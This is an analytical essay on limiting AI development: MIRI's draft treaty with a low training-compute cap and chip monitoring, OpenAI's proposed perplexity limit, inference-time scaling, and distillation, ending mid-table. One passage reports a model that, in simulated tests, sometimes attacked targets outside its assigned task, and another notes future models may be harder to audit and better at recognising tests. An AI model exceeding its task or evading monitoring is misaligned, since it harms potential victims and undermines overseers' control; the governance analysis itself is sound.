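It would be better to end a long cap in stages, and Finke also envisages gradual increases. Four tenfold increases would cover even a 2,000-fold gap. With six months for testing after each of the first three, developers would wait another year and a half for complete freedom, but regulators could stop the process if an intermediate model proved dangerous.

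## MIRI's draft treaty: a low training cap with inference left free

The draft treaty that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025 has no expiry date. MIRI proposed it because, according to its *Summary* (2026), catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds a superhuman AI with present methods. Scher and colleagues think it could take decades to learn how to build one safely, so their training cap would have to last as long. They set the cap at 10²⁴ FLOP, far below the training compute of the leading models of 2025. People could keep using every model that already existed.

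### The thresholds and the reasons for them

| Line | Rule | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | training above it needs approval and monitoring | $22,000 for the run |
| 10²³ FLOP | no post-training of older models above it | $225,000 for the run |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | no training above it | $2.2 million for the run |
| 16 H100 chips | larger clusters must be in declared, monitored facilities | $500,000 to buy |

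The costs of the runs assume, as before, chips that work at a quarter of their peak speed and rent for $2 an hour.

Nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would need, and Scher and colleagues think too high a cap would do enormous harm, so they chose a figure slightly below the compute used to train some strong open models of the time. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues don't expect a model trained within the cap with 2025 algorithms to be dangerous, and they wanted a buffer against better algorithms. That buffer is small, because if the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, a developer could have matched DeepSeek-V3 within the cap a year after its release, at about the time MIRI published the draft.

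The 10²³ FLOP limit exists because many older models are open-weight. Governments can't stop people from running copies they already have, but they can stop large modifications, which take many chips. The limit is tight enough to rule out post-training like DeepSeek-R1's, which took about a fifth of the model's 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or eight times what the draft would allow. Ordinary updates would still fit, since 10²³ FLOP is enough to train a model with 100 billion parameters on about 170 billion tokens of new text, at six operations per parameter for each token. The draft applies the limit to each run and doesn't specify whether successive runs on one model count together, but inspectors could refuse to approve the later ones.

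To train a model with more than 10²² FLOP, a developer must submit its code and data, use only techniques on an approved list, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors who are physically present. Scher and colleagues chose this threshold because models of that size have so far seemed harmless and because hobbyists would not exceed it by accident. By monitoring runs above the threshold, the treaty's technical body would also learn how capable a model can now be made with a given amount of compute.

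Their example of 16 H100s reaching 10²² FLOP in about a week is correct. An H100 can do about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations per second, so 16 of them at half speed do 1.58 × 10¹⁶. At that rate, they would take 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days, to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. With more precise sixteen-bit numbers, both times would double.

All these figures are guesses, as Scher and colleagues say. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by two MIRI researchers, also warns that the drafters are not policymakers or experts in international law.

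### Why a low cap needs a register of small clusters

A cap works only if someone can detect the runs that break it. A forbidden run on 16 H100s would take about two years, which Scher and colleagues consider impractical, so they would let people own that many without registering them. But 100 chips would reach the cap in about four months, and 1,000 chips in twelve days. Governments would therefore have 120 days to find every larger cluster and bring it into a declared facility. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely, but the technical body would have to approve any move or sale.

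The training cap determines how large a cluster can be before governments must register it. With a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, a forbidden run would take two years on 1,600 H100s, which cost about $50 million, so governments could ignore anything smaller. Lowering the cap a hundredfold lowers the registration threshold to 16 H100s, which covers many universities and medium-sized companies. In a talk given before the draft came out, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) put the threshold at eight H100s, and the draft allows it to be lowered to that figure.

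Small clusters are also the hardest to find. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to locate data centres with 10,000 chips, are unsure about those with 1,000, and think those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. A government that hid 1,000 chips could exceed the training cap in under two weeks, possibly without its rivals ever finding out.

The draft also requires monitoring of chip production, because the register would soon be out of date if new chips could leave the factory untracked. This is probably the easiest part, since one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90% of the most advanced processors. The treaty's Executive Council, initially the United States and China, could also limit how many AI chips the world makes each year. The limit would allow replacements and modest growth, but not a stockpile that a country could use for a quick forbidden training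 run after leaving the treaty.

Large data centres are easy to find but could break the cap quickly. At the speed in MIRI's example, 100,000 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 2.8 hours. Occasional inspections could easily miss a run this short, so the draft requires continuous monitoring on site. Inspectors could use tamper-proof cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun samples of the declared work. If they still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

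Inference is therefore free only where inspectors can distinguish it from training. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that chips that can securely report their own workloads are two to five years away. Until then, a data centre that refused foreign inspectors might have to stop serving customers. The draft offers military and intelligence sites less intrusive checks, which would make agreement easier but could leave other countries less sure that these sites were complying.

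### Why the cap also needs limits on research

Better algorithms weaken a fixed cap and could even make it possible to train a dangerous model on 16 chips. The draft therefore bans or supervises research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or trainable with much less compute. It also bans or supervises research on training across scattered clusters and on designing better AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted.

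*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) tests whether a compute cap would slow this research without a separate ban, by limiting the experiments researchers can run. Peter Barnett, who works at MIRI and co-wrote the draft treaty with three others, listed 36 innovations used in pretraining Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, then estimated the compute behind the experiments in each original paper. About half of the innovations would still have been possible if researchers had been limited to the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, or to eight H100s.

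The best-known example is the transformer, the design behind most current language models. The experiments in the original paper together took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Sixteen H100s could repeat them in 42 minutes at the speed in MIRI's example, and the draft wouldn't require telling anyone. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no total compute, because they do the same calculation more efficiently and researchers only had to test them briefly, though some of those tests needed many chips at once.

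Barnett counts only published experiments, so he misses failed attempts and much of the later testing at larger scale. He also leaves out post-training and the unpublished methods of companies such as OpenAI. But researchers would use compute more carefully if they had less of it, so a cap might block fewer innovations than he estimates.

Barnett's trend suggests that caps could become more effective. Among innovations that needed a meaningful amount of compute, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, the median would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028, and a cap at that level might slow progress. MIRI's cap would have less effect than this suggests, because it limits the compute used in each run, while Barnett's hypothetical cap limits a researcher's total.

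On this evidence, the cap needs a separate research ban, but the ban would be very hard to verify. When an important experiment takes less than an hour on unregistered chips, inspectors have to watch people instead of hardware. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies employ roughly 5,000 researchers. They propose that inspectors interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors inside some organisations. In his talk, Scher called this "one of our big question marks".

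The wording of the research ban also affects how free inference is. Article VIII, the research clause on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, covers anything that improves the efficiency of AI "development, deployment, or use". OpenAI might therefore need permission to make ChatGPT cheaper to run. The November draft focuses on training methods, but its commentary still lists inference algorithms among the things to restrict.

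### Whether sparing inference keeps the treaty narrow

| Who | What stays free | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| People who use a chatbot | everything existing models can do | no better general-purpose models |
| A company that fine-tunes models | runs below about $22,000 | approval above that, and a ban above about $225,000 for older models |
| An owner of more than 16 H100s | running existing models | registration, monitoring and possible shutdown |
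| A chip designer | producing current designs | little or no work on better chips, and perhaps limited output |
| A frontier developer | selling existing models | no large training runs or research on general abilities |

The technical body could exempt safe projects above the cap, such as self-driving cars or medical technology. Most people who use AI would probably notice little change in the first year. Inference could become more plentiful, because companies would have chips left over from training.

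After that, the restrictions on chips would start to limit inference. Companies could add customers only as fast as the Executive Council let chip production grow, and each new chip would be little better than the last. A treaty that left inference free but froze chip design would therefore still disrupt the growth plans behind Anthropic's computing contracts.

The draft is therefore narrow only in that it leaves most uses of existing AI alone. It would directly affect thousands of researchers, the whole AI chip industry and anyone with half a million dollars' worth of chips. Belfield's case for a narrow rule, by contrast, depended on covering five to ten companies. A higher cap would need a much smaller register but would allow more dangerous models.

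### Permanent toleration of older models

MIRI's draft would let existing models stay in use indefinitely, including the 50 to 100 that had exceeded the cap by mid-2025, whereas the EU gives older models until August 2027 to meet its rules. The largest model on Epoch AI's list, Grok-3, used 460 times the compute that the draft allows. Its owner could keep selling it, but no newcomer could train a model with nearly that much compute. This exemption would protect today's leading developers from new rivals, although free open-weight models would limit what they could charge.

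The older models would also not be routinely tested. The draft explicitly lets the technical body evaluate models from declared training and post-training, but gives it no such explicit power over models that someone just keeps running. Yet better prompting can reveal new abilities in an old model, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge.

The treaty would allow any model trained before it took effect. Its thresholds reflect what seemed safe in 2025, but governments that signed in 2028 would also be accepting the frontier models trained in the intervening three years. Developers who expected the treaty would have a strong reason to finish their largest runs before it took effect.

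Negotiators could remove that incentive by allowing only models finished before the talks began. Inspectors would then have to check which model each data centre was running, and they could do little about newer models that developers had already published. Temporary limits on training during the talks would avoid both problems, if governments could agree on them quickly.

### Whether existing models are safe enough to run freely

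*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) states that leaving inference free assumes existing AI systems are not catastrophically dangerous. It counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if the model could cause catastrophic harm directly, if it could substantially help to develop systems that could, or if someone could modify it to do either.

To control such a model, governments would have to monitor inference. They could look for forbidden work, such as designing biological weapons or automating AI research, or they could allow chips to run only approved models. Either would be much harder than monitoring training, because a model that needs 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train can run on a few.

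The draft's 16-chip threshold would not help here. Barnett estimates that the largest leading open models have about one terabyte of parameters. Sixteen H100s have 1.28 terabytes of memory, so an unregistered cluster could probably run one of these models. Eight H100s would have too little memory unless someone compressed the model.

Events in 2026 have made the assumption harder to defend. In September, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cyber capability, the highest level in its safety framework. The UK's AI Security Institute tested an early version with its cyber safeguards switched off. In simulations, the model sometimes attacked targets outside its assigned task, considerably more often than an earlier OpenAI model did.

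These findings don't prove that Astra could cause a catastrophe. OpenAI defines its own levels, the institute's attacks were simulated, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. But anyone who stole the parameters could try to remove the safeguards, and Barnett's definition includes models that become dangerous after modification. Governments could no longer assume that every existing model was safe to tolerate.

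They could respond by keeping inference free for most models and allowing the few most dangerous ones to run only in large, monitored data centres. That would not affect most businesses, but it would work only while the dangerous models' parameters stayed secret. Barnett thinks that if the parameters leaked, stopping people from running the model could become effectively impossible. Even deleting a closed model would not reassure other countries, because developers make many copies during training and cannot prove they have destroyed them all.

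### Objections, and the cost of waiting

A reader of Forethought's newsletter, commenting on a different plan, doubted that the United States and China could agree on which research to allow and preferred to control compute, which is easier to measure. MIRI's draft leaves such decisions to the technical body, but each country has a veto on the Executive Council. In an emergency, the body's director could lower the cap immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. Either country could therefore block a lasting reduction, leaving the cap too high as algorithms improved.

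Others object that the treaty would give governments too much power over research. Scher and colleagues accept this risk, but argue that superintelligence controlled by one to ten people would threaten freedom far more. American courts might still reject the research ban. Scher pointed out in his talk that the courts have never settled whether the government may treat privately developed nuclear ideas as secret from the moment they exist.

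The draft may also be too lenient, since a country that left the treaty could quickly switch its inference chips to a forbidden run. To prevent this, Scher and colleagues would require a departing country to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters, and would allow other countries to use force as a last resort. If governments instead dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, but everyone would lose the benefits of existing AI.

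Scher and colleagues argue against the most obvious alternative, waiting for clearer evidence of danger, because, they say, nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, and chips will spread in the meantime. Barnett adds that it would be "far less costly" to avoid training dangerous models than to contain them afterwards. Neither paper gives estimates for this comparison, but it is plausible, since containment would need most of the same inspections and would extend them to inference.

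An early cap could still be a mistake if the danger never appeared. Suppose the cap cost the world $1 trillion in lost benefits, and containing a dangerous model later would cost $5 trillion. On cost alone, acting early would be worthwhile only if the chance of needing to contain such a model were above 20%. If containment might fail and the model might then kill everyone, a much smaller chance would justify the cap. Scher and colleagues argue from a 10% risk of extinction, so someone who thinks the risk is negligible will reach a different answer even with the same economic figures.

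Barnett also recommends easier steps that governments could take before they decide on a cap. They could track AI chips, keep chip production concentrated in a few places, develop ways to monitor data centres and require developers to report dangerous abilities. These steps would help governments enforce a later cap faster, but they would not stop a developer from training a dangerous model in the meantime.

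## OpenAI's proposed pretraining limit and inference-time scaling

MIRI's draft treaty has to restrict research because better algorithms weaken a cap on compute. OpenAI has proposed a limit on how well a pretrained model can predict text, which would apply however little compute the training used. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, set out the idea in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay OpenAI published on 22 November 2026 with scores for its own models going back to GPT-3.5. If developers had adopted such a limit in 2023, it would probably have allowed the reasoning models of the next two years.

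### What log-perplexity measures

A language model reads text one token at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. To calculate log-perplexity, a developer takes the probability *p* that the model assigned to each token that actually came next, and averages −log *p* over the whole text. Lower scores are better, and a model that always assigned the correct token a probability of 1 would score 0. Perplexity is *e* raised to that average when the developer uses natural logarithms, as is usual. A perplexity of 2 means that the model's predictions are about as uncertain as a coin toss.

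Developers test the model on text they kept out of its training data. OpenAI uses a fixed snapshot of its own code for this test, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% | GPT-3.5, fluent conversation |
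| about 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% | GPT-4, useful step-by-step reasoning |
| below 0.8 | below 2.2 | above 45% | major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| about 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% | solutions to open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | about 2.0 | about 50% | unknown new abilities |

These small differences compound with each token. Over a 100-token passage, a model that scores 0.76 assigns the real text about three million times the probability that a model scoring 0.91 does.

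Pachocki thinks pretraining creates a model's abilities, while prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning mostly bring them out. Although nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which perplexity score, he prefers perplexity to ordinary benchmarks for tracking progress over many years, because models outgrow the benchmarks. The tests researchers used for GPT-2 and GPT-3 were already too easy for GPT-4.

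### The limit and its release condition

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and on a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour that they must reach before crossing it. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of trouble in the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. He expects models in the 0.68 to 0.70 window to be harder to audit and better at recognising when they are being tested. He doesn't say the first limit should fall in that window, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out that he gives neither a number nor a date.

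OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the proposal in a second essay on 30 November. They argue that OpenAI should not build AI too far beyond people to control, even if it is perfectly aligned with human wishes. They would let the limits move as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards at each of a series of capability thresholds, and the test at the first would be whether people can still monitor the model. Altman and Brockman call perplexity their closest approximation of a model's IQ, but they too would use it alongside other evaluations.

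A perplexity limit's main advantage over a compute cap is that it covers better algorithms as well as bigger runs, since both lower perplexity. Pachocki thinks AI systems might produce a great many advances in pretraining as early as 2027, and a fixed compute cap would not account for any of them. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, doubts that perplexity is exactly the right measure but considers it much better than compute alone because it reflects algorithmic progress.

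Pachocki concedes that perplexity has several weaknesses. It doesn't correspond to any task that people care about, and researchers at Google DeepMind add that a low score doesn't prove a model accurate. Developers also use different test sets and training data, and they divide text into tokens differently. A model with longer tokens has more to predict at each step. Microsoft avoided the differences in tokens and test sets when it reported a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, close to that of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, because it uses OpenAI's tokens and had permission to use OpenAI's test set. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggests that other companies report bits per byte, which divides the model's total uncertainty by the length of the text and so doesn't depend on the choice of tokens.

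Nobody knows the lowest achievable score either, since some of what programmers write is unpredictable. If halving the distance to that minimum takes 100 times as much compute, moving from 0.76 to 0.69 would take about 8 times as much if the minimum is 0.5 and about 46 times as much if it is 0.6. If compute for the largest runs keeps growing at its recent rate of 4.6 times a year and algorithms don't improve, a developer would reach 0.69 in 16 months in the first case and in two and a half years in the second. Companies could therefore agree on a limit without knowing how soon it would affect them.

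Pachocki's most important concession is that reasoning before answering makes a model far more capable without changing its perplexity at all.

### What a limit at GPT-4's level would have allowed

Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's chart as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. He attributes nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period to post-training and reasoning, with the exception of GPT-4.5, which was a larger model. If developers had agreed in 2023 not to go meaningfully below GPT-4's score, the limit would probably have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed GPT-5.

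Pachocki's description of the chart supports this. He reports a steep acceleration in 2026, and GPT-5.2 dates from December 2025. But his text gives no score for GPT-5.2, so the comparison depends on the plotted points.

Those points may be misleading. The Oxford researcher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that it is possible, since OpenAI acknowledges having little held-out data. He also mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in how OpenAI split text into tokens. If the newer method used 5% fewer tokens for the same code, a newer model that scored 0.91 would have scored about 0.86 by the old method. In that case pretraining did improve between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and a limit at GPT-4's level might have covered some of the reasoning models after all.

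Another measure of their improvement is the 50% time horizon, estimated by METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents. It is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a human expert needs for the task. METR (2026) put GPT-4's horizon at 3.5 minutes, the reasoning model o3's at 121 minutes and GPT-5's at 214 minutes, about 60 times GPT-4's. The estimates are uncertain, but even the bottom of GPT-5's range is 17 times the top of GPT-4's. METR later found a mistake in its statistics. If correcting it cut GPT-5's horizon by a fifth and left GPT-4's unchanged, GPT-5's would still be nearly 50 times as long.

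METR's tests of GPT-4o and o3 give a closer comparison of an ordinary chat model with a reasoning model. On the same new tasks and testing software, GPT-4o had a time horizon of 5 minutes and o3 had a time horizon of 119 minutes.

These figures combine the effects of post-training, inference and better agent software, and they probably overstate what reasoning models can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and that a program can score the results. Agents do worse on messier work. But cybersecurity is one of the dangers that a limit is supposed to address, so a limit that missed a 60-fold gain there would have a serious gap, even if office work had barely changed.

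### How more inference improves answers

Ellis-Mohr and colleagues distinguish sequential from parallel uses of inference compute. In sequential use, the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. It can build on every token it has written, which lets it divide a problem into steps and revisit mistakes.

In the parallel kind, the model attempts the same problem many times. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. Someone still has to find a successful attempt. Software can check every attempt at a computer program or a formal proof, but there is no such check for an essay. Choosing the most common answer works only if the model gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one. Developers can also combine the two kinds by letting the model branch into several lines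 of reasoning and continue the best ones.

Neither method helped early language models much. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues explain that a weak model produced mostly bad attempts, lost coherence in long texts and often had as much trouble checking an answer as writing one. Users also wanted immediate replies. Better base models helped, and reinforcement learning helped further. Rewarding reasoning that ends in a correct answer can teach a model to use a long chain of reasoning well and to judge its own attempts, so it no longer needs a separate checking model.

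Accuracy rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of inference compute. Going from 1,000 tokens to 10,000 adds about as many percentage points as going from 10,000 to 100,000, which takes ten times as many additional tokens. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) converts such gains into the extra training compute that would have had the same effect. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) adds an example from OpenAI's early reasoning models.

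| Case | Extra inference | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling, mathematics benchmark | 10 times | like 5 times the training compute | Pistillo and Villalobos |
| Repeated sampling, coding benchmark | 1,000 times | like more than 100 times the training compute | Pistillo and Villalobos |
| General tasks | 100 to 1,000 times | like about 100 times the training compute, then a plateau | Pistillo and Villalobos |
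| Mathematics and coding, at the high end | 100,000 to 1 million times | like 1,000 to 10,000 times the training compute | Pistillo and Villalobos |
| o3 compared with o1-mini | 10,000 times | no plateau yet | Ord |

Pistillo and Villalobos warn that most of these estimates come from experiments designed for other purposes. Games provide cleaner evidence because the same model can play with and without extra computation. AlphaGo Zero reached a rating of 5,185 when it searched ahead through possible moves, but only 3,055, about the level of a human professional, when it played its network's top-rated move without searching. Under the standard rating formula, the version without search would win roughly one game in 200,000 against the version with it. But Go has fixed rules and a definite winner, so it is close to the best case for gains from extra computation at inference.

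### Ord's argument about training thresholds

Ord published his essay in early 2025, soon after o1 and o3 appeared. He starts from estimates that a tenfold increase in inference often improves performance as much as a threefold to tenfold increase in pretraining. This gives a rule of thumb, with both quantities in powers of ten:

effective training compute = pretraining compute + 0.7 × increase in inference

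Ord gives the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP whose user increases inference compute 10,000-fold. By his rule, this increase of four powers of ten is equivalent to 2.8 powers of ten more training compute, so the model performs like one trained with 10²⁶·⁸, or about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which Ord rounds to 10²⁷. The model's training compute was a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk, but it performs like a model trained with several times the American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP.

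He concedes that many techniques for using extra inference currently plateau, and that getting further takes substantial research, so someone who gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times the usual inference would probably waste most of it. But he thinks the plateaus are receding quickly, and cites o3 as evidence.

Ord also objects to the obvious fix, which is to count inference compute as well as training compute toward the limit. The same model could then be above or below the limit depending on how people use it, so regulators would be supervising uses as well as models.

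Ord suggests a two-part threshold as a possible compromise. It would cover every model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP of pretraining, plus any model above a lower figure, such as 10²⁴, whose developer had post-trained it to benefit from heavy inference. Regulators could apply this without monitoring how people use the models, because post-training happens before release and leaves records. Ord worries that the rule would be more complex and less clear-cut than a single threshold. The bigger drawback may be that, in 2026, developers routinely train their models to reason, so the lower threshold would cover most serious general-purpose models. That might be tolerable for a reporting requirement, but a training cap that broad would be nearly as strict as MIRI's.

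Developers can also use inference to train better models. AlphaGo Zero's developers had the program play 25,000 games with search, trained it to predict the moves that search had found, and repeated the process nearly 2,000 times. Ord thinks something similar might work for language models, though it could also stall early. If it does work, a company could improve its best model internally without a new pretraining run and without outsiders noticing. A perplexity limit would catch this only if the improved model also became better at predicting the test text.

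### Counting inference towards a threshold

Pistillo and Villalobos propose a rule of the kind Ord distrusts. They start from the inference compute they consider normal for a model of a given size. If a developer uses more, a regulator works out how much additional training would have produced the same improvement and treats the model as if it had received that training.

In their example, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP normally uses about 10¹¹ FLOP of inference, and the developer raises this to 10¹⁵. They call this an increase of three powers of ten, equivalent to about two powers of ten more training compute, and conclude that the model counts as a 10²⁶ FLOP model and crosses the EU threshold. But going from 10¹¹ to 10¹⁵ is an increase of four powers of ten. They probably meant 10¹⁴, which they use correctly a few pages earlier.

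The slip doesn't change the outcome, because the total is well above 10²⁵ either way. By their own estimates, the gain for general tasks levels off at about two powers of ten, so the total stays at 10²⁶. For mathematics and coding, four powers of ten of inference would be worth roughly 2.5 powers of ten of training, which would bring the total to around 3 × 10²⁶.

Their baseline of 10¹¹ FLOP is a more serious problem. They define inference compute as the amount used for a whole request, but a model with 50 billion parameters, at two operations per parameter, needs about 10¹¹ FLOP to produce a single token. An ordinary answer of 1,000 tokens would take 10¹⁴ FLOP. Read literally, the rule would count every such answer as excess inference and move the model from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP. A regulator could fix the baseline by basing it on the length of a typical answer, but would then have to decide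 what is typical, and answers have been getting longer as models reason more.

Even with a sensible baseline, it is unclear whom the rule should bind. A company that hosts its own model can limit the compute used for each request. Nobody can do that for an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so the same model could be below the threshold for most users and above it for one. Pistillo and Villalobos also expect enforcement to be difficult. If heavy inference can replace a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 in training compute for mathematics and coding, regulators would have to monitor models trained with as little as 10²² FLOP, of which there are many hundreds.

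### Why pretraining might still be the right thing to limit

Heavy inference is expensive, and users pay for it again with every task. Ord describes a typical model of GPT-4's generation as having a trillion parameters, 10¹³ tokens of training data and 1,000 tokens per answer. With 100,000 times the usual inference, each answer would take 100 million tokens and cost at least $450 at the prices used earlier. No company could offer that to hundreds of millions of people. If a model needs 100 times the usual inference to reach some ability, its developer's chips can run only a hundredth as many copies. The ability would therefore spread more slowly, and society would have longer to react.

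This reply works well where the danger comes from mass use, but less well where a few answers are enough. Someone trying to design a weapon or break into a bank would pay $450, and so would a company using AI to develop its next model. The cost also falls quickly. *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier* reports that the organisation behind the ARC reasoning tests found a 390-fold improvement in efficiency within a year. At that rate, a result that cost $3,900 in computing would cost $10 a year later. One benchmark may not be representative, but even a tenth of that improvement would soon make expensive reasoning affordable for ordinary use.

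A better reply is that inference-time scaling depends on pretraining. Pachocki writes that GPT-4 was the model that could use step-by-step reasoning productively, and that this led OpenAI to develop reasoning models. If developers had stopped at GPT-3.5's score of 0.99, the later gains might have been much smaller or absent. A pretraining limit can therefore restrain inference-time scaling too if it takes effect before anyone has a base model good enough to reason well, but by 2026 developers already had such models.

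Pretraining may also have become the main source of progress again. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's base models began to improve with GPT-5.3 and were vastly better by GPT-6.2, and that the company uses a still better model internally. Pachocki attributes most of this improvement to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to contributions from AI. He reports that OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year when a base model at about 0.76 suddenly began to solve them.

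Mowshowitz accepts the account of what happened, but not necessarily the explanation for it. Perplexity, post-training and inference all improved over the same months, so the better base model may explain only part of the gains. OpenAI could largely settle the question by giving two base models with different perplexity scores the same post-training and inference budget, then publishing the difference in their performance.

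There is some reason to expect gains from reasoning to slow. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that METR's measure has recently grown about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Developers could at first multiply their spending on reinforcement learning many times over because they had spent so little on it. Once that spending takes up a sizable share of the compute budget, it can grow only as fast as the budget does.

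### How much of the danger the limit would cover

Evidence from 2023 to 2025 suggests that a perplexity limit alone would be a poor safeguard. If the chart is right, developers could have stayed within the limit while the length of tasks their models could handle grew from a few minutes to several hours. A limit set at today's frontier would probably allow similar growth. OpenAI's model at 0.76 is a much stronger starting point than GPT-4 was, and developers have had only months to learn how much post-training and inference can improve its performance.

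The limit would do more against abilities that nobody has foreseen. Pachocki's proposal is aimed mainly at these, and ordinary tests are weakest at finding them because a developer can't test for something it hasn't thought of. Stopping at a known score would give researchers time to study the models they already have. It might also keep models within the range where monitoring still works, if better pretraining is what makes them harder to audit.

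The "other measurements" would have to cover what the perplexity limit does not. To address inference-time scaling, developers could test each model with the largest inference budget that anyone could plausibly afford, and repeat the tests as inference becomes cheaper. If a model failed, they would need to restrict how people use it, whatever its perplexity. Altman and Brockman's proposal allows this because its thresholds concern capability in general. Neither essay explains what would happen to a model that met the perplexity limit but failed another test.

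Another problem is that no other developer had accepted the limit when OpenAI proposed it, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). Microsoft supported the transparency and published its own score, a much smaller commitment than accepting the limit. Anthropic has said it prefers capability tests. It may also be unable to publish comparable figures before 14 December, when the quiet period after its sale of shares ends.

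### How far the burden would spread

The economic case for the limit is considerably stronger. OpenAI's revenue more than tripled between 2024 and 2025. In Mowshowitz's view, its base models hardly improved in that period, apart from GPT-4.5. Many of the new customers would probably have come anyway, since ChatGPT was still spreading. But a company can evidently sell much more for at least a year or two by improving post-training and using more reasoning, while the quality of its pretraining stays roughly the same. The losses from a pretraining limit might therefore be smaller at first than OpenAI's dependence on new models suggests.

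The limit would also interfere with less research than a ban on large runs or a low compute cap. Developers could keep pretraining new models that didn't score better than the limit, including smaller models that do the same work more cheaply. Companies behind the frontier could keep catching up. A limit at 0.76 would not affect Microsoft, at 0.819, until its models improved further. More firms would reach the limit as training became cheaper, but it would not have to be tightened as algorithms improved, so it would not end up forbidding the ordinary work of a university or start-up a few years later.

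These advantages depend on leaving inference unrestricted. If governments counted inference towards the limit, they would have to supervise hundreds of cheap models and the companies that run them. Some treaty drafts already go further and limit how fast models run. Testing the strongest models with large inference budgets would be far less burdensome because only a few developers would have to do it, but a failed test could still lead to restrictions on customers who had never trained a model.

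## DeepSeek and distillation: copying capability below the threshold

Distillation can give a model abilities that would otherwise take far more training compute. In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek published six small models distilled from its reasoning model R1, and the smallest beat GPT-4o at competition mathematics. A threshold on training compute does not cover runs of that size. Defenders of a training cap can reply that distillation requires a stronger model to learn from, so capping the strongest models would also limit the models distilled from them.

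### How distillation works

Researchers call the stronger model the teacher and the model that learns from it the student. The developer collects questions, runs the teacher on them, usually discards answers that fail some check, and trains the student to predict the rest. The student has normally already been pretrained, so this is a form of fine-tuning.

How much the student learns from each example depends on how much of the teacher's output the developer can see. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is", and the teacher gives Canberra a probability of 90%, Sydney 6% and other words the rest. A developer who has all these probabilities can train the student to match them by minimising −Σ *q* log *p* over all next tokens, where *q* is the teacher's probability for a token and *p* is the student's. The student then learns from a single example that Sydney is a more plausible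 wrong answer than "banana".

A developer who has only the teacher's text sees the word "Canberra" and minimises −log *p* for that one token. With enough samples, this teaches the same thing as training on the teacher's full probabilities, because Sydney will turn up in about 6% of the samples, but it takes many more examples. Getting the full probabilities normally requires access to the teacher's parameters, whereas any customer can collect text.

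Reasoning traces are also text, and developers train on them in the same way. They contain the steps the teacher wrote before its answer, including false starts and corrections, so the student can learn how to reach an answer as well as the answer itself. Some companies hide these traces or show customers only a summary. A teacher can also grade a student's attempts during reinforcement learning. A Reuters report in The News, *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*, describes this as distillation too.

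### DeepSeek's small models

DeepSeek generated 800,000 samples with R1 and used them to fine-tune open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families. It did no reinforcement learning on the students. Its paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), gives these scores, in per cent, for a single attempt at each problem:

| Model | AIME 2024, competition mathematics | GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | LiveCodeBench, programming |
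|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, for comparison | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
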